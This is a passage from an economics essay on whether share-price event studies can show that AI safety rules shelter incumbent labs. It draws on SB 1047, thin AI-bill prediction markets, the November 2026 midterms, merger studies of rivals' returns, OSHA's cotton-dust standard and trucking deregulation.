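Here $\Delta p_i$ is the change in probability on date $i$, $r_i$ is the abnormal return and $s$ is the daily noise. With noise of 2%, the standard error of the estimated effect is 3.8%, compared with 10% for a study of the signing alone. If the bill fails, the dates of its setbacks are also useful, because shares should recover on those days. Omitting those dates, or choosing dates because the shares moved, would bias the result.

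The method assumes that $k$ stays the same, but amendments can change it. For example, Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that Anthropic's involvement led to amendments to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The amendments clarified that a developer would not face punishment unless its model harmed the public. Share reactions in the spring and in September would therefore have been to different versions of the bill.

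A veto should produce the opposite reaction to enactment, because it takes the probability of the law to zero. If investors had thought Newsom 50% likely to sign, and the law would have lowered Alphabet's value by 1%, then Alphabet should have gained 0.5% on the veto. But the veto came on Sunday, 29 September, so regular trading couldn't reflect it until Monday, along with everything else investors had learned since Friday's close. Prices from within the day can't separate news that arrived over a weekend. Newsom also asked for a different bill and a task force to design new guardrails, and California later adopted SB 53. So even a clean measurement of Monday's reaction would compare SB 1047 with whatever investors expected to replace it, rather than with having no rule.

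### Taking the odds from a prediction market

The probabilities used so far are made up, and in most event studies they are guesses. Prediction markets can provide better estimates. Their contracts pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

*How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) demonstrates the method on the 2004 US presidential election. On the afternoon of election day, leaked exit polls favoured John Kerry. George W. Bush's odds dropped by about 30 points and S&P 500 futures fell by about 0.7%. Between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., as officials counted the votes, Bush's odds rose by 65 points and the futures rose by 1.3%. Dividing each price change by the change in odds gives two estimates of how much more the market was worth under Bush, 2.3% and 2.0%. The paper's estimate using every half-hour of the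 period is 2.1%, with a standard error of 0.5%.

They then worked out what someone without those odds might have found. They tried nine plausible event windows and three guesses at Bush's chances beforehand (30%, 50% and 90%), which gave 27 estimates. The estimates ranged from −7.5% to +12.8%, and only one was 2.1%.

Errors in the assumed odds don't cancel out over many events either. They pull the estimated effect towards zero. For the elections from 1928 to 1996, assuming every race was a coin toss gave a Republican effect of 1.3% (standard error 0.9%), while using odds from historical betting markets gave 3.0% (standard error 1.2%). Misjudging how far investors anticipated each AI rule will therefore tend to make the rules look as if they don't matter.

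Prediction markets offer contracts on AI bills, but trading is thin. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reports that traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, gave such a bill a 13% chance at the end of May 2026. Total trading since the previous November had come to about $99,000. A June snapshot in Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows 597 traders and only about $13,500 available to trade against. Struct's *will ai chip export licensing become law this year* shows four traders and a total volume of $41 for a contract that names the AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip exports, as a qualifying bill.

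Prices in markets this thin are poor measures of what investors believe. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 87% of markets on the year's congressional races held less than $10,000, so a modest bet could move the odds. The terms of the AI safety contract are also a problem, because it pays out whether Congress bans certain models, limits training or only restricts some uses of AI, such as dealing with customers, and those laws would affect a frontier lab very differently. The contract also expires on 31 December 2026. If a law slipped to the following spring, the contract would be worthless, even though the law would cost the labs nearly as much as one passed before the deadline.

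### Elections as surprises

Election markets are much bigger, and elections change the prospects of many laws at once. That makes an election a stronger test of regulation in general than of any one bill. For a particular law, the expected reaction has an extra step:

$$r = (1 - p_0) \times (q_1 - q_0) \times k$$

Now $p_0$ is the winning party's pre-election chance of victory, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the chances that the law passes if that party wins and if it loses. Kundu's study of Trump's 2016 victory estimates the effect of the whole expected programme of deregulation, which avoids the middle term.

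Kundu sorted 2,413 US companies into four groups according to how many federal restrictions applied to their industries. Chemical makers, oil refiners and utilities were in the most regulated group. After Trump's win, that group's shares outperformed the least regulated group's by about 4%, which was worth about $25 million to the average company in it. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight had given Trump a 28% chance, so the price change reflected only 72% of the full effect. Kundu therefore divided 4% by 0.72 and got about 5.6%. The exact odds don't change this estimate much, because the win was a surprise. If investors had given Trump only a 15% chance, the estimate would be 4.7%.

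Heavily regulated companies also underperformed when Trump's chances fell. On 30 July 2016 FiveThirtyEight had Trump marginally ahead, and the odds then swung sharply to Hillary Clinton. On the next trading day the most regulated companies returned 0.7% less than the least regulated ones, though the gap did not last ten days. To check the main result, Kundu ran the same comparison on 252 randomly chosen days. The largest one-day advantage for the regulated group was 0.4%, compared with about 2% on the day after the election.

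So investors thought that regulation, on average, cost the regulated companies money. But among heavily regulated companies, those in concentrated markets did worse after Trump won, which matters for the capture debate. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration was associated with a return about 2.3% lower, relative to companies in the least regulated industries. Kundu interprets this as a sign that investors expected deregulation to expose sheltered incumbents to competition.

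### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, after a campaign in which AI and its data centres were an issue. The result was largely expected. Four days earlier, the odds of a sweep on Kalshi, another prediction market, were 68%, up from 30% at the start of the year (Forster 2026, *Bettors Make Bold Prediction Ahead of Election Day*). Trading in that contract had reached $73.3 million, more than 700 times the trading in the AI safety contract. By the eve of the election the odds were about 3 to 1 in favour (Chinn 2026, *Prediction Markets on the Congressional Balance of Power Odds*). On election day, an average of three markets gave Democrats a 77.3% chance of winning the Senate, the harder chamber, and a 94% chance of winning the House (Hindustan Times 2026, *US midterms 2026*). That left only about a quarter of the effect of a sweep to show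 up in prices.

AI-linked shares still moved a lot the next day, some up and others down. The figures below come from The Straits Times' *US stocks surge as US midterm results drive oil down*, except those for the chip funds, which come from Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq Surge Ahead After Democratic Sweep*.

| Shares | Return on 4 November |
|---|---|
| Amazon and Microsoft | more than +6% each |
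| Basket of seven largest technology companies | +2.2% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% |
| Nasdaq-100 | +0.9% |
| Two semiconductor funds | about −3% each |
| Energy companies in the S&P 500 | −4.8% |

Companies that run data centres for others fared worst. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 8.6% during the session, according to KSL's *US stocks rally as the Dow soars more than 1,000 points*.

Dividing the chip funds' abnormal return by the size of the surprise gives an estimate of the full effect of a Democratic Congress, but the estimate depends on the odds used. If the funds normally move one for one with the S&P 500, their abnormal return was about −4.6%. A surprise of 25 points then gives an effect of −18%, while Forster's odds of 68% give −14% and the 80.2% from polling models gives −23%. The division also multiplies the noise. If the funds' daily noise is 2%, the estimate of −18% has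 a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

A deeper problem is that the sweep contract measures the wrong surprise. Democrats also won in Republican strongholds and took several governorships. Troise (2026), in *From high-flying AI stocks to tariff-hit alcohol companies*, attributed the swings in Nvidia and other AI shares to worries that Democratic victories in statehouses could slow construction, particularly in Texas. Keith Parker of the bank UBS also expected the biggest near-term effect to come from state regulation of data centres. Investors may have been 77% sure of the Senate but much less sure of Texas. If so, the surprise was larger than 25 points, and −18% overstates the effect.

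The election also changed many things unrelated to AI. Investors expected Democrats to push for an end to the war with Iran, and Brent crude fell by 10%. Government bonds rallied. By the end of the week, big defence companies had lost between 4% and 12%, while the hospital operator HCA had gained 6.9% on hopes of more federal health funding. SpaceX, which owns xAI, fell by 5%, and Tesla, which Musk also runs, fell by 10.1%. Troise attributed both declines to concern that Congress would investigate Musk, so SpaceX's fall may not reflect expectations about AI rules. The Nasdaq-100 had also entered a correction on the Monday, after disappointing technology earnings that were unrelated to the vote.

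The predicted reaction to a safety law was small anyway. Suppose the sweep raised the chance of a strict federal law by only 20 percentage points, because Trump could still veto it, and that the law would cut a lab's value by 20%. The sweep was a 23-point surprise, so the expected return is 0.23 × 0.20 × −20%, or −0.9%. The moves on 4 November were several times larger, which is another reason to think investors were mostly reacting to something else.

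Using the months before the election instead would bring in more variation in the odds, but the results could mislead. Mint's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026) reported that the Democrats' Senate odds on Kalshi rose from about 63% on 2 October to 74% on 2 November. AI shares came under pressure over roughly the same period, so a regression would probably suggest that Democrats are bad for AI. Yet falling shares can hurt the party in power, and public anger about data centres could have both helped Democrats and worried investors. When Snowberg and colleagues compared the S&P 500 with Bush's odds over the whole 2004 campaign, the apparent Bush effect was as high as 24%. It was 2% on election night, when people had already voted and share prices could no longer influence the result.

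They also applied the election-night method to the 2006 midterms, when Democrats likewise took both houses from a Republican president's party. The change in Senate control lowered the S&P 500 by 0.2%, and the change in House control had no detectable effect. Measuring prices into the next afternoon would have captured the reaction to Donald Rumsfeld's resignation as defence secretary and attributed a gain of more than 2% to the Democrats' House victory. A similar study of 2026 could use overnight futures on the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100. Separating the effect on Amazon from the effect on Nvidia would be harder, since few people trade individual shares overnight.

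The Standard's *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data center stocks tumble* reported that some large technology companies rose because investors expected slower construction to give them a competitive advantage, and that smaller builders fell because a slowdown would strain their finances. Sacks could fairly cite this as large companies gaining from restraint. But investors had also been complaining that the same companies spent too much on AI, and a limit on everyone would save them money even if it kept no competitor out. Amazon may also have gained from cheaper oil, which helps its retail customers and lowers its delivery costs. The restrictions covered permits and tax breaks for data centres, not the testing of dangerous models.

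## What price pattern would show that a rule protects incumbents?

A rise in the incumbents' own shares would not be enough to show it. Complying with a rule costs money, but the rule may also keep challengers away, change how much customers want to buy, and limit how fast a company can grow. The abnormal return combines all four effects:

$$r = -c + s + d - g$$

Here $c$ is the compliance cost, $s$ is the value of protection from challengers, $d$ is the change in demand and $g$ is the value of the growth the company gives up. All are percentages of the company's value before the news.

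Two hypothetical rules, neither of which limits growth, could both raise an incumbent's share price by 2%. The first costs the incumbent 2% of its value but adds 3% through protection from competitors and 1% through higher demand. The second also costs 2% and gives no protection, but adds 4% through demand because customers trust tested models more. The first rule restricts competition, while the second may serve customers well. A researcher who sees only the 2% rise can't distinguish between them, because it combines four unknown effects (compliance cost, protection, demand and limits on growth). Even with a good estimate of the compliance cost, the other three would remain unknown.

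The growth term can change sign, because a limit on every lab at once would also save them money, as with the data-centre limits that investors expected after the midterms. Some evidence from the drug industry suggests that share prices reflect this kind of change. In *Evaluating Mergers in the Presence of Dynamic Competition Using Impacts on Rivals*, Filson, Olfati and Radoniqi found that merged companies in large pharmaceutical deals later spent less on research, relative to their size, when rivals' shares had reacted better to the merger. This is consistent with weaker competition. Less research is probably bad for patients, but slower research is the stated purpose of a managed pace for frontier AI, so the same rise in share prices could accompany either a cartel or a safety measure that works.

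### Why shareholders' gains don't measure the public's losses

Incumbents and the public can each gain or lose from a rule, in any combination. The rules in this table are invented.

| | The public gains | The public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents gain | A government laboratory tests every model for free to see whether it helps people make biological weapons. Hospitals and banks become more willing to buy AI. | Every developer needs a licence and a $20 million audit that checks paperwork but not safety. Small developers give up. |
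| Incumbents lose | A lab must hold back any model that can break into power grids until it fixes the problem. | A regulator must approve every update, including security fixes, and takes three months over each one. |

Sacks fears a rule like the $20 million audit, while supporters of safety rules hope for one like the hold on dangerous models. An event study of incumbents' shares can distinguish between the rows of this table but not between its columns.

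A fall in incumbents' shares doesn't prove that a rule is good. If a rule required a three-month approval for every update, their shares would fall, and customers would be running software with known security holes while they waited. Incumbents' shares can also fall when a rule protects them from competition. If compliance costs an incumbent 5% of its value and protection adds back 3%, its shares fall by 2%. Its challengers might lose 15%, and if some of them close, the market becomes more concentrated.

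Even when a rule only protects an incumbent, the shareholders' gain differs from the public's loss. Suppose a lab sells 100 million subscriptions at $200 a year that each cost $150 to provide. It can't charge more because challengers would enter. A new rule keeps them out, so the lab raises its price to $210, and 4 million customers cancel. The lab earns an extra $10 on each of the remaining 96 million subscriptions, or $960 million, and loses its $50 margin on the 4 million, or $200 million. Its annual profit rises by $760 million. The remaining customers pay the extra $960 million. Those who cancelled lose about $20 million, because the subscription was worth slightly more to them than the old price. In total, customers lose about $980 million a year, $220 million more than the lab gains.

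At a 10% discount rate, the extra profit adds $7.6 billion to the lab's value, or 0.8% for the $900 billion lab in the earlier example.

But if the rule also prevents $500 million a year in harm to people outside the market, society as a whole gains, even though customers still lose $980 million. To win approval from someone who counts shareholders' profits as part of the public interest, the rule would have to prevent at least $220 million of harm, or at least $980 million for someone who doesn't count them. If the lab would never have paid for that harm, its shares rise by the same 0.8% whether the rule prevents a billion dollars of it or none.

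### What other companies' shares add

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by looking at other groups that the rule affects, including challengers, suppliers (which sell the labs chips, electricity and data-centre space) and customers (businesses that use AI models in their products or offices). The table gives the expected sign of each group's abnormal return depending on whether the rule mainly protects incumbents, restrains them, or expands demand by making AI more trustworthy.

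| Group | Protection | Restraint | Demand expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | + | − | + |
| Challengers | − | + if exempt, − if covered | + if they can also win customers' trust |
| Suppliers | usually − | − | + |
| Customers | − | unclear | + |

Chip suppliers' share prices help to identify demand expansion, because the labs need more chips only if they sell more AI. They don't separate protection from restraint, because a protected lab that raises its prices sells less and needs fewer chips, and a restrained lab also needs fewer. Comparing incumbents with challengers separates those two hypotheses better, especially if the rule exempts small firms. Under restraint, customers wait longer for better models but suffer fewer failures, so their share prices could rise or fall.

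We can tell the first two invented rules apart by also looking at challengers' share prices. Under the protective rule, challengers might spend 4% of their value on compliance, lose 5% in business to the incumbents and gain 1% from higher demand, so their shares would fall 8%. Under the rule that builds trust, they might spend 4% on compliance and gain 4% from higher demand, so their shares wouldn't move.

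Suppose a rule makes every developer publish the results of a good safety test. The challengers' models do badly and customers switch, so the challengers' shares fall 8% and the incumbents' shares rise 2%. These returns are the same as under the protective rule, but here customers are choosing the safer product because they know more about it. Customers' own share prices could distinguish the two cases, because protection raises what customers pay, while better information helps them choose.

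That signal would be faint for most companies. If a bank spends 0.5% of its revenue on AI and keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, a 10% rise in AI prices lowers its profit by only 0.5%. The bank's shares move by more than that on most days for other reasons.

### Rivals' shares in merger research

Economists have faced a similar problem with mergers. When two competitors merge, their combined value may rise because they will run more efficiently or because they will face less competition and can charge more. As Chicago Booth explains, Espen Eckbo and Robert Stillman addressed this by looking at the merging companies' rivals. Rivals' shares should rise if the merger will raise prices across the market, since they can charge more too, and fall if it will produce a more efficient competitor. A government challenge to the merger should reverse either reaction.

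Schumann (1989), in *The Effects of FTC Antitrust Challenges on Rival Firms 1981-1987*, reviews both studies, which were published in 1983. Stillman examined 11 mergers that US authorities had challenged and found no unusual returns for rivals in nine of them. Only one clearly fitted the theory that the merger would raise prices, and one was ambiguous. Stillman concluded that the authorities had mostly challenged harmless mergers.

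Eckbo studied 65 challenged mergers. Rivals' shares rose when companies announced the mergers, as they should if product prices were about to go up, but did not fall when the government challenged them. Eckbo concluded that the mergers were not anticompetitive, and that rivals' shares rose because each announcement showed investors that other firms in the industry could also become more efficient by merging. In a 1985 follow-up, Eckbo and Wier found the same pattern in 82 mergers and recommended that the government allow all but the very largest mergers.

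Schumann, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), repeated the analysis on 37 mergers that the agency had challenged between 1981 and 1987. The average results were similar to Eckbo's: rivals gained 1.1% over the three days around a merger announcement and did not react significantly to the challenge. But rivals with below-median market shares gained 3.3% over the 21 days around the challenge. They gained nothing over the central three days, so the result depends on using a long window.

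Blocking a merger between large firms may help small rivals by stopping the large ones from becoming more efficient. It may also make the small rivals more likely to be taken over, since the authorities are less likely to object to their sale. In June 1986, for example, the FTC moved to block Pepsi's purchase of Seven-Up and Coca-Cola's purchase of Dr Pepper. By the end of the year, investment groups led by Hicks & Haas had bought Dr Pepper and Seven-Up's US business, and controlled about 14% of the soft-drink market. Schumann's evidence weakly favours the takeover explanation, because the small rivals that nobody bought lost their share-price gains within six months.

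If a challenge to a merger helps small rivals and hurts large ones, the average effect on rivals can be zero even when the merger would have raised prices. Schumann concluded that Eckbo's pattern fits harmful mergers as well as harmless ones. Takeovers could distort a test of AI rules in a similar way. If heavy compliance costs pushed challengers to sell to large labs, investors might bid up the challengers' shares in the hope of a takeover premium, even though the rule would make the market more concentrated.

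A larger mismatch is that the merger test and the AI dispute concern different harms. Eckbo and Stillman were looking for mergers that let every firm in the market charge more, so they treated gains for rivals as the warning sign. Sacks complains that safety rules would hurt small companies and help large ones, which is exclusion. *Event Studies in Merger Analysis* (Klein, 2020) lists the expected reactions to seven possible effects of a merger. Greater efficiency and exclusion would produce the same pattern, in which both merging firms gain and their competitors lose. The published safety test raises the same problem, because it hurt challengers by informing customers.

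Competitors' shares can also fall because a merger announcement reveals that they have lost a race to buy the target, whether or not the merged firm will be more efficient. *Industry Concentration and Welfare* (Fridolfsson and Stennek, 2010) shows with a model that this can happen even when the merger is anticompetitive.

The most promising approach is to include customers' share prices. In *The Competitive Effects of Mergers*, Mullin, Mullin and Mullin (1995) studied the US government's attempt to break up U.S. Steel, which began in 1911 and failed in 1920. They measured how news of the case affected the share prices of U.S. Steel, its main rivals and companies that bought steel. The pattern implied that a break-up would have lowered steel prices and raised output.

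Mullin and Mullin used the share prices of steel customers to study a lease that added to U.S. Steel's already large holdings of iron ore. Shares in railroads, which were major buyers of steel, rose significantly on news of the lease. That fits a gain in efficiency that would make steel cheaper better than it fits the view, held by many people, that the lease was a way to keep ore from competitors. Either would have hurt U.S. Steel's rivals. Railroads also carried ore and steel, however, so their shares may have risen partly because investors expected more freight. Railroads were especially useful to study because they bought so much steel. A test of AI rules would need listed companies that depend on buying AI to a similar degree, so the bank in the earlier example would be a poor choice.

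### A harmful merger that the test missed

Most merger studies use share prices to judge mergers whose true effects are unknown. In *Can Event Studies Detect Anticompetitive Mergers?*, McAfee and Williams (1988) instead chose a merger that had clearly reduced competition and checked whether the method would have detected this.

In March 1979 Xidex bought Kalvar, a competitor in vesicular film, which is used to copy microfilm. Three months later it closed Kalvar's only plant and dismissed the production staff, so it is hard to argue that the merger made production more efficient. Barton and Sherman compared the price of vesicular film with that of diazo film, a partial substitute with similar production costs, and found that the ratio rose by about 25% after the merger. They estimated that Xidex, which had paid $6.0 million for Kalvar, made $7.9 million in extra profit from the deal over two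 years.

The rivals' share prices did not reflect any of this. McAfee and Williams looked at four listed companies that made either type of film, and then at 3M alone, the only other maker of vesicular film. They used five event windows around the first newspaper report of the merger and five around the report of the FTC's complaint in September 1980. Three of the 20 estimates are statistically significant, and all three are the opposite of what we would see if investors had expected rivals to benefit from higher prices. Over the three days around the complaint, for example, the four rivals' shares gained about 1.5% a day, when they should have fallen. Taken alone, that gain might suggest that the merger was good for customers, but McAfee and Williams consider the results as a whole too weak to support any theory.

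The likely reason is the rivals' size. 3M had revenue of $4.7 billion in 1978, while the whole industry's sales of both types of film came to $59.5 million. Even if 3M had made all those sales, a 25% price rise would have added less than $15 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue. Other mergers had the same problem. McAfee and Williams collected revenue figures for 293 of the rivals in Eckbo's study. Only 15% earned more than three quarters of their revenue in the target's industry category, and nearly a third earned less than a quarter there.

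One merger can't show how often the method fails, but the explanation applies directly to AI. A rule could greatly change what Alphabet or Microsoft earns from AI without visibly moving the company's share price. Many challengers have no share price. Schumann had to drop eight mergers for this reason, because the rivals were private companies or nonprofits. A study of AI rules would also lose companies, including the startups that Sacks says the rules would hurt.

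### What defenders of the method have shown

The method works better when a rival's business is concentrated in the affected market. Warren-Boulton and Dalkir (2001), in *Staples and office depot*, studied a proposed merger between two chains of office-supply shops, which the companies abandoned after the FTC challenged it. The market had only one other rival, and its share-price reactions were highly significant. Share data gave an estimate of the merger's effect on shop prices that closely matched independent estimates. Warren-Boulton and Dalkir also used the changing probability that the merger would go through, much as the previous section's method uses the changing odds that a bill will pass.

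To account for Eckbo's explanation that mergers signal efficiencies to the whole industry, Simpson and Hosken compared the rivals in four retail mergers from the late 1980s with retailers in cities the mergers didn't affect. News about how to run shops more efficiently should help both groups, while higher local prices should help only the rivals. After this adjustment, rivals still gained from two of the four mergers, which is some evidence that those two reduced competition. For AI, a similar study could compare challengers that a rule covers with similar companies that it doesn't, perhaps because they sell only in another country, since news about AI in general would affect both groups.

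Larger samples help too. Clougherty and Duso found that rivals generally gain when companies announce a large merger between competitors. Klein studied 1,751 US mergers between 1997 and 2017, each worth more than $1 billion, and identified each target's closest competitors by comparing product descriptions in annual filings. The three closest competitors gained up to 1% on average, and more distant ones did not gain. The gains were larger in more concentrated markets, so Klein concluded that investors expected at least some of the mergers to weaken competition. Klein calls this evidence circumstantial, which seems right, since good news about an industry's prospects could also have raised competitors' shares. Studies of AI regulation also won't have a sample this large.

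Duso, Gugler and Yurtoglu (2006), in *Is the Event Study Methodology Useful for Merger Analysis?*, compared rivals' share reactions to 167 mergers that the European Commission had reviewed with estimates of how the mergers later affected those rivals' profits. When share reactions were measured from 25 days before the announcement to five days after it, their correlation with the effect on profits five years later was 0.46. For a three-day window it was −0.25, so a rise in a rival's shares tended to precede worse profits.

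The long-window result, which Duso and colleagues regard as support for event studies, is weaker support than it sounds because the correlations in the same long window for the first three years after the merger were close to zero. A month-long window may suit mergers, because news of them often leaks, but around an AI rule it could easily include several model releases. Even if share prices predicted rivals' profits perfectly, they wouldn't show whether customers had gained or lost.

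### Events that should have opposite effects

A further check is to look at a second event that should reverse the effect of the first. If a rule would help incumbents and hurt challengers, incumbents' shares should rise relative to challengers' when the legislature passes the bill and fall after a veto. An unrelated event, such as a model release, might cause one of these movements, but unrelated events are unlikely to cause both.

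The two reactions should also be proportional to the changes in probability. For example, a law might add 2% to the incumbents' value and take 5% off the challengers', a difference of 7 percentage points. If approval by the legislature raises the law's chance of taking effect from 40% to 70%, and a veto then reduces it to zero, the incumbents should beat the challengers by 2.1 points on the approval (0.3 × 7) and trail them by 4.9 points on the veto (0.7 × 7).

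It is better to subtract the second day's gap from the first's than to test each date separately and require a significant result on both. If each separate test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect and the tests are independent, both succeed only 9% of the time. In the earlier example with five incumbents and five challengers, the gap on one day had a standard error of 0.98%, so the difference between the two days' gaps has a standard error of 1.39%. The expected difference here is 7 points, which is five standard errors and easy to detect. If the law shifted the groups' relative values by only 2 points, the expected difference would be 1.4 standard errors, and the test would usually miss it.

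A price reversal after a veto would show that investors were reacting to the rule, but not why. A veto would undo the price effects of both the protective rule and the published safety test, so this check can't replace data on customers.

The absence of a reversal is also hard to interpret. In the merger studies, Eckbo relied heavily on the finding that rivals' shares did not fall when the government challenged a merger. Klein objects that this may only reflect low statistical power. Some challenges also came years after the merger was announced, and by then investors may have changed their minds about the industry.

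Researchers can at least check whether the second event was news by looking at the share prices of the companies with the most at stake. In Schumann's sample, the targets' shares fell by 4.4% over three days when the FTC decided to seek a court order against a merger, but hardly moved when the agency settled a case by agreement. Investors may have expected those settlements, in which case the rivals' lack of reaction is not evidence about competition.

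SB 1047 is an imperfect candidate for this check because Newsom asked for a replacement, so his veto did not simply undo the legislature's vote. The comparison also needs challengers with share prices, and most of the startups on whose behalf investors fought the bill were not publicly traded.

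## What did these tests find in other regulated industries?

The closest precedent for an AI safety rule is probably the limit that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set on cotton dust in textile mills. Years of breathing the dust can cause byssinosis, or brown lung, a disabling lung disease. Mill owners profited from the cotton while workers bore much of the harm, so the public-interest theory predicts that a limit would cost the owners money. Economists who tested this prediction with share prices reached opposite conclusions.

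### The cotton-dust dispute

OSHA issued its standard in June 1978. The textile industry fought it in court, but it took effect in the summer of 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 1981.

Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that a rule that raises companies' costs can still enrich some of them. Suppose cloth sells for $1.00 a yard, and the rule adds 2 cents a yard to a modern mill's costs but 10 cents to an old mill's. If enough old mills close, the price might rise to $1.06. The modern mill then earns 4 cents a yard more than it did before the rule.

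Maloney and McCormick tested the effect of OSHA's cotton dust regulation using the monthly returns of 14 textile firms over twelve months, with 1980 as the event year, according to *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995). Both cotton firms and firms that used man-made fibres earned positive abnormal returns. They also found gains for copper, lead and zinc smelters after the Supreme Court, in 1973, let stand a ruling that protected air already cleaner than federal standards required. That ruling made it harder to build new smelters in places with clean air.

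Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, re-examined the cotton dust standard using daily stock returns around 17 events in its development. No single event had a detectable effect. Their best estimate for all the events together, though rough, was that cotton firms lost about 23% of their value. Larger firms did no better than smaller ones. They concluded that investors expected a loss somewhere between an insignificant one and the one implied by OSHA's original cost forecast.

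The choice of dates probably explains much of the disagreement. By 1980 the standard had been public for two years, so share prices should already have reflected most of its expected cost. A year of returns also includes everything else that happened to textile companies, including that year's recession. If a portfolio of textile shares has daily noise of 1%, its noise over 250 trading days is about 16%, and only a reaction beyond 31% is significant. Seventeen two-day windows would lower that cut-off to about 11%. (The real data must have been noisier than this, given how wide a range Hughes and colleagues allowed.)

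The gains for man-made fibre firms are also ambiguous. Those firms may have gained because the rule made cotton cloth more expensive and customers switched. But good news for the whole textile industry, unrelated to dust, would also have raised both groups' shares.

The main economic disagreement is about imports. Maloney and McCormick's mechanism works only if the price of cloth rises, and foreign mills did not have to obey OSHA. According to Feroz and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues cited evidence that imports responded strongly to prices, so American mills could not have raised their prices by much. If imports had held the price at $1.00 in the example above, the modern mill would have lost 2 cents a yard. AI companies covered by an American law would face the same limit on raising prices if customers could easily switch to foreign models that the law didn't cover.

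A later study, *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* (Freedman and Stagliano, 1991), found that cotton textile shares also fell on news of the Supreme Court's ruling. They fell less at companies that had already published figures for the expected cost, which suggests that those companies' investors were better prepared. Overall, the evidence suggests that the mills lost value, though how much is very uncertain.

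### What happened to the mills and the workers

Cotton dust is a useful case because researchers could later compare investors' expectations with what happened. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000) reported that the share of cotton textile workers with byssinosis fell from about 12% just before the standard to 0.68%, and the number of cases from about 12,000 to 700. OSHA was judging its own rule, but everyone who commented on its review, including employers and trade associations, wanted to keep the standard.

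The standard also required much less capital spending than OSHA had forecast, $153 million rather than $550 million in 1977 dollars. Many mills complied by buying faster, cleaner machinery instead of adding ventilation to old equipment, and the industry's productivity growth rose from 2.5% a year to 3.5%. Investors who relied on OSHA's forecast would have marked the shares down too far. An event study can therefore measure investors' expectations accurately and still give a poor estimate of what a rule ends up costing.

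Feroz and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by using company accounts from 1974 to 1991. They compared revenue with assets, equity and costs, allowed for import competition, and found that surviving firms became more efficient after 1981. This is weak evidence that the standard helped them. Among the 28 surviving textile firms, the efficiency index was below zero in five of the eleven later years, and 1991 alone contributed more than half of the eleven-year total. This group also excludes firms that closed or left the industry.

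Their evidence on small firms seems to contradict OSHA's, but both can be true because they cover businesses of different sizes. Between 1974 and 1991, the number of smaller listed textile companies fell by 43%, compared with 24% for larger ones, though among clothing companies the two groups shrank at about the same rate. OSHA counted 21% more establishments with fewer than 20 employees in 1992 than in 1977, but even a small listed company is usually much bigger than that. People who disagree about whether AI rules hurt "small" developers could also be using different definitions of "small".

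In *Cotton dust regulation*, Viscusi (1985) agreed that the standard improved workers' health and cost less than expected, but judged that its costs still far exceeded the value of its benefits. He also noted that large textile firms now seemed to have a vested interest in keeping the standard.

That makes sense even if the standard had cost them money, because they had already paid for the machinery. Suppose a large mill spends $10 million on machinery to comply with a rule, and the rule's protection from competition is worth $4 million to it. Adopting the rule lowers the mill's value by $6 million, and repealing it after the mill has bought the machinery lowers that value by another $4 million. A company can therefore lose from a rule and later lobby to keep it. An AI lab that has already built large testing teams may be in this position before any law passes, since much of the cost of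 a testing requirement would fall on labs without such teams.

A costly rule can also leave share prices almost unchanged. *The Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* examined 35 electricity companies whose power plants faced new pollution limits. Their shares did not noticeably fall after President George H. W. Bush announced the proposals in June 1989, or after three other possibly relevant events in the previous year. One likely reason is that state regulators often let utilities recover such costs from their customers. AI labs have no such arrangement, but those with loyal customers might still pass on some costs.

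### Trucking and railroads

Trucking provides much stronger evidence that regulation sheltered incumbents. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) controlled who could carry freight between states. It typically rejected new carriers that would harm existing ones, and it let carriers set their rates together. The ICC began to loosen these controls in 1978, and Congress wrote most of the ICC's reforms into law in 1980.

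If the controls had protected trucking firms, the firms' share prices should have fallen when the controls were lifted. Rose (1985), in *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry*, found that deregulation announcements lowered trucking firms' values by 8% to 19%. Rose (1988), in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, estimated that 32 carriers lost a total of more than $872 million in 1986 dollars.

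The case is convincing because researchers didn't have to rely on share prices alone. Truckers could buy and sell the ICC certificates that gave them the right to operate, and the average price fell from $500,000 in the mid-1970s to $15,000 in 1982. Customers also paid less. Between 1978 and 1984, the largest regulated carriers' revenue for moving a ton of freight one mile fell by 14% to 24% after inflation, depending on the type of carrier. The number of interstate trucking firms roughly doubled between 1975 and 1985.

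Even here, share prices didn't reflect many of the losses. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, had also benefited from the lack of competition. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that union drivers' wage advantage over non-union drivers fell from 50% to less than 30%, which cost union members between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. The $872 million that shareholders in the 32 carriers lost was a one-time loss.

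Opponents of deregulation also argued that it would make trucks less safe. Rose found little sign of this in the national accident figures, although some early evidence suggested that new carriers had worse safety records than established ones. Rose argued that if trucks were not safe enough, the government should inspect them and enforce safety standards rather than control entry, which was a clumsy way to prevent accidents. The same distinction applies to AI, where a rule could make every developer pass the same test or let an agency reject a developer because the market already has enough of them.

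The ICC regulated railroads as well, with nearly the opposite effect.

| | Trucking | Railroads |
|---|---|---|
| Main restrictions | New entry and price cuts | Route closures, mergers and price rises |
| Incumbents' view of deregulation | Mostly opposed | Strongly in favour |
| Freight revenue per ton-mile, after inflation | Down 14–24%, 1978–84 | Down 21%, 1975–85 |
| Effect on owners | Share values fell 8–19% | Operating income rose about 160%, 1975–85 |

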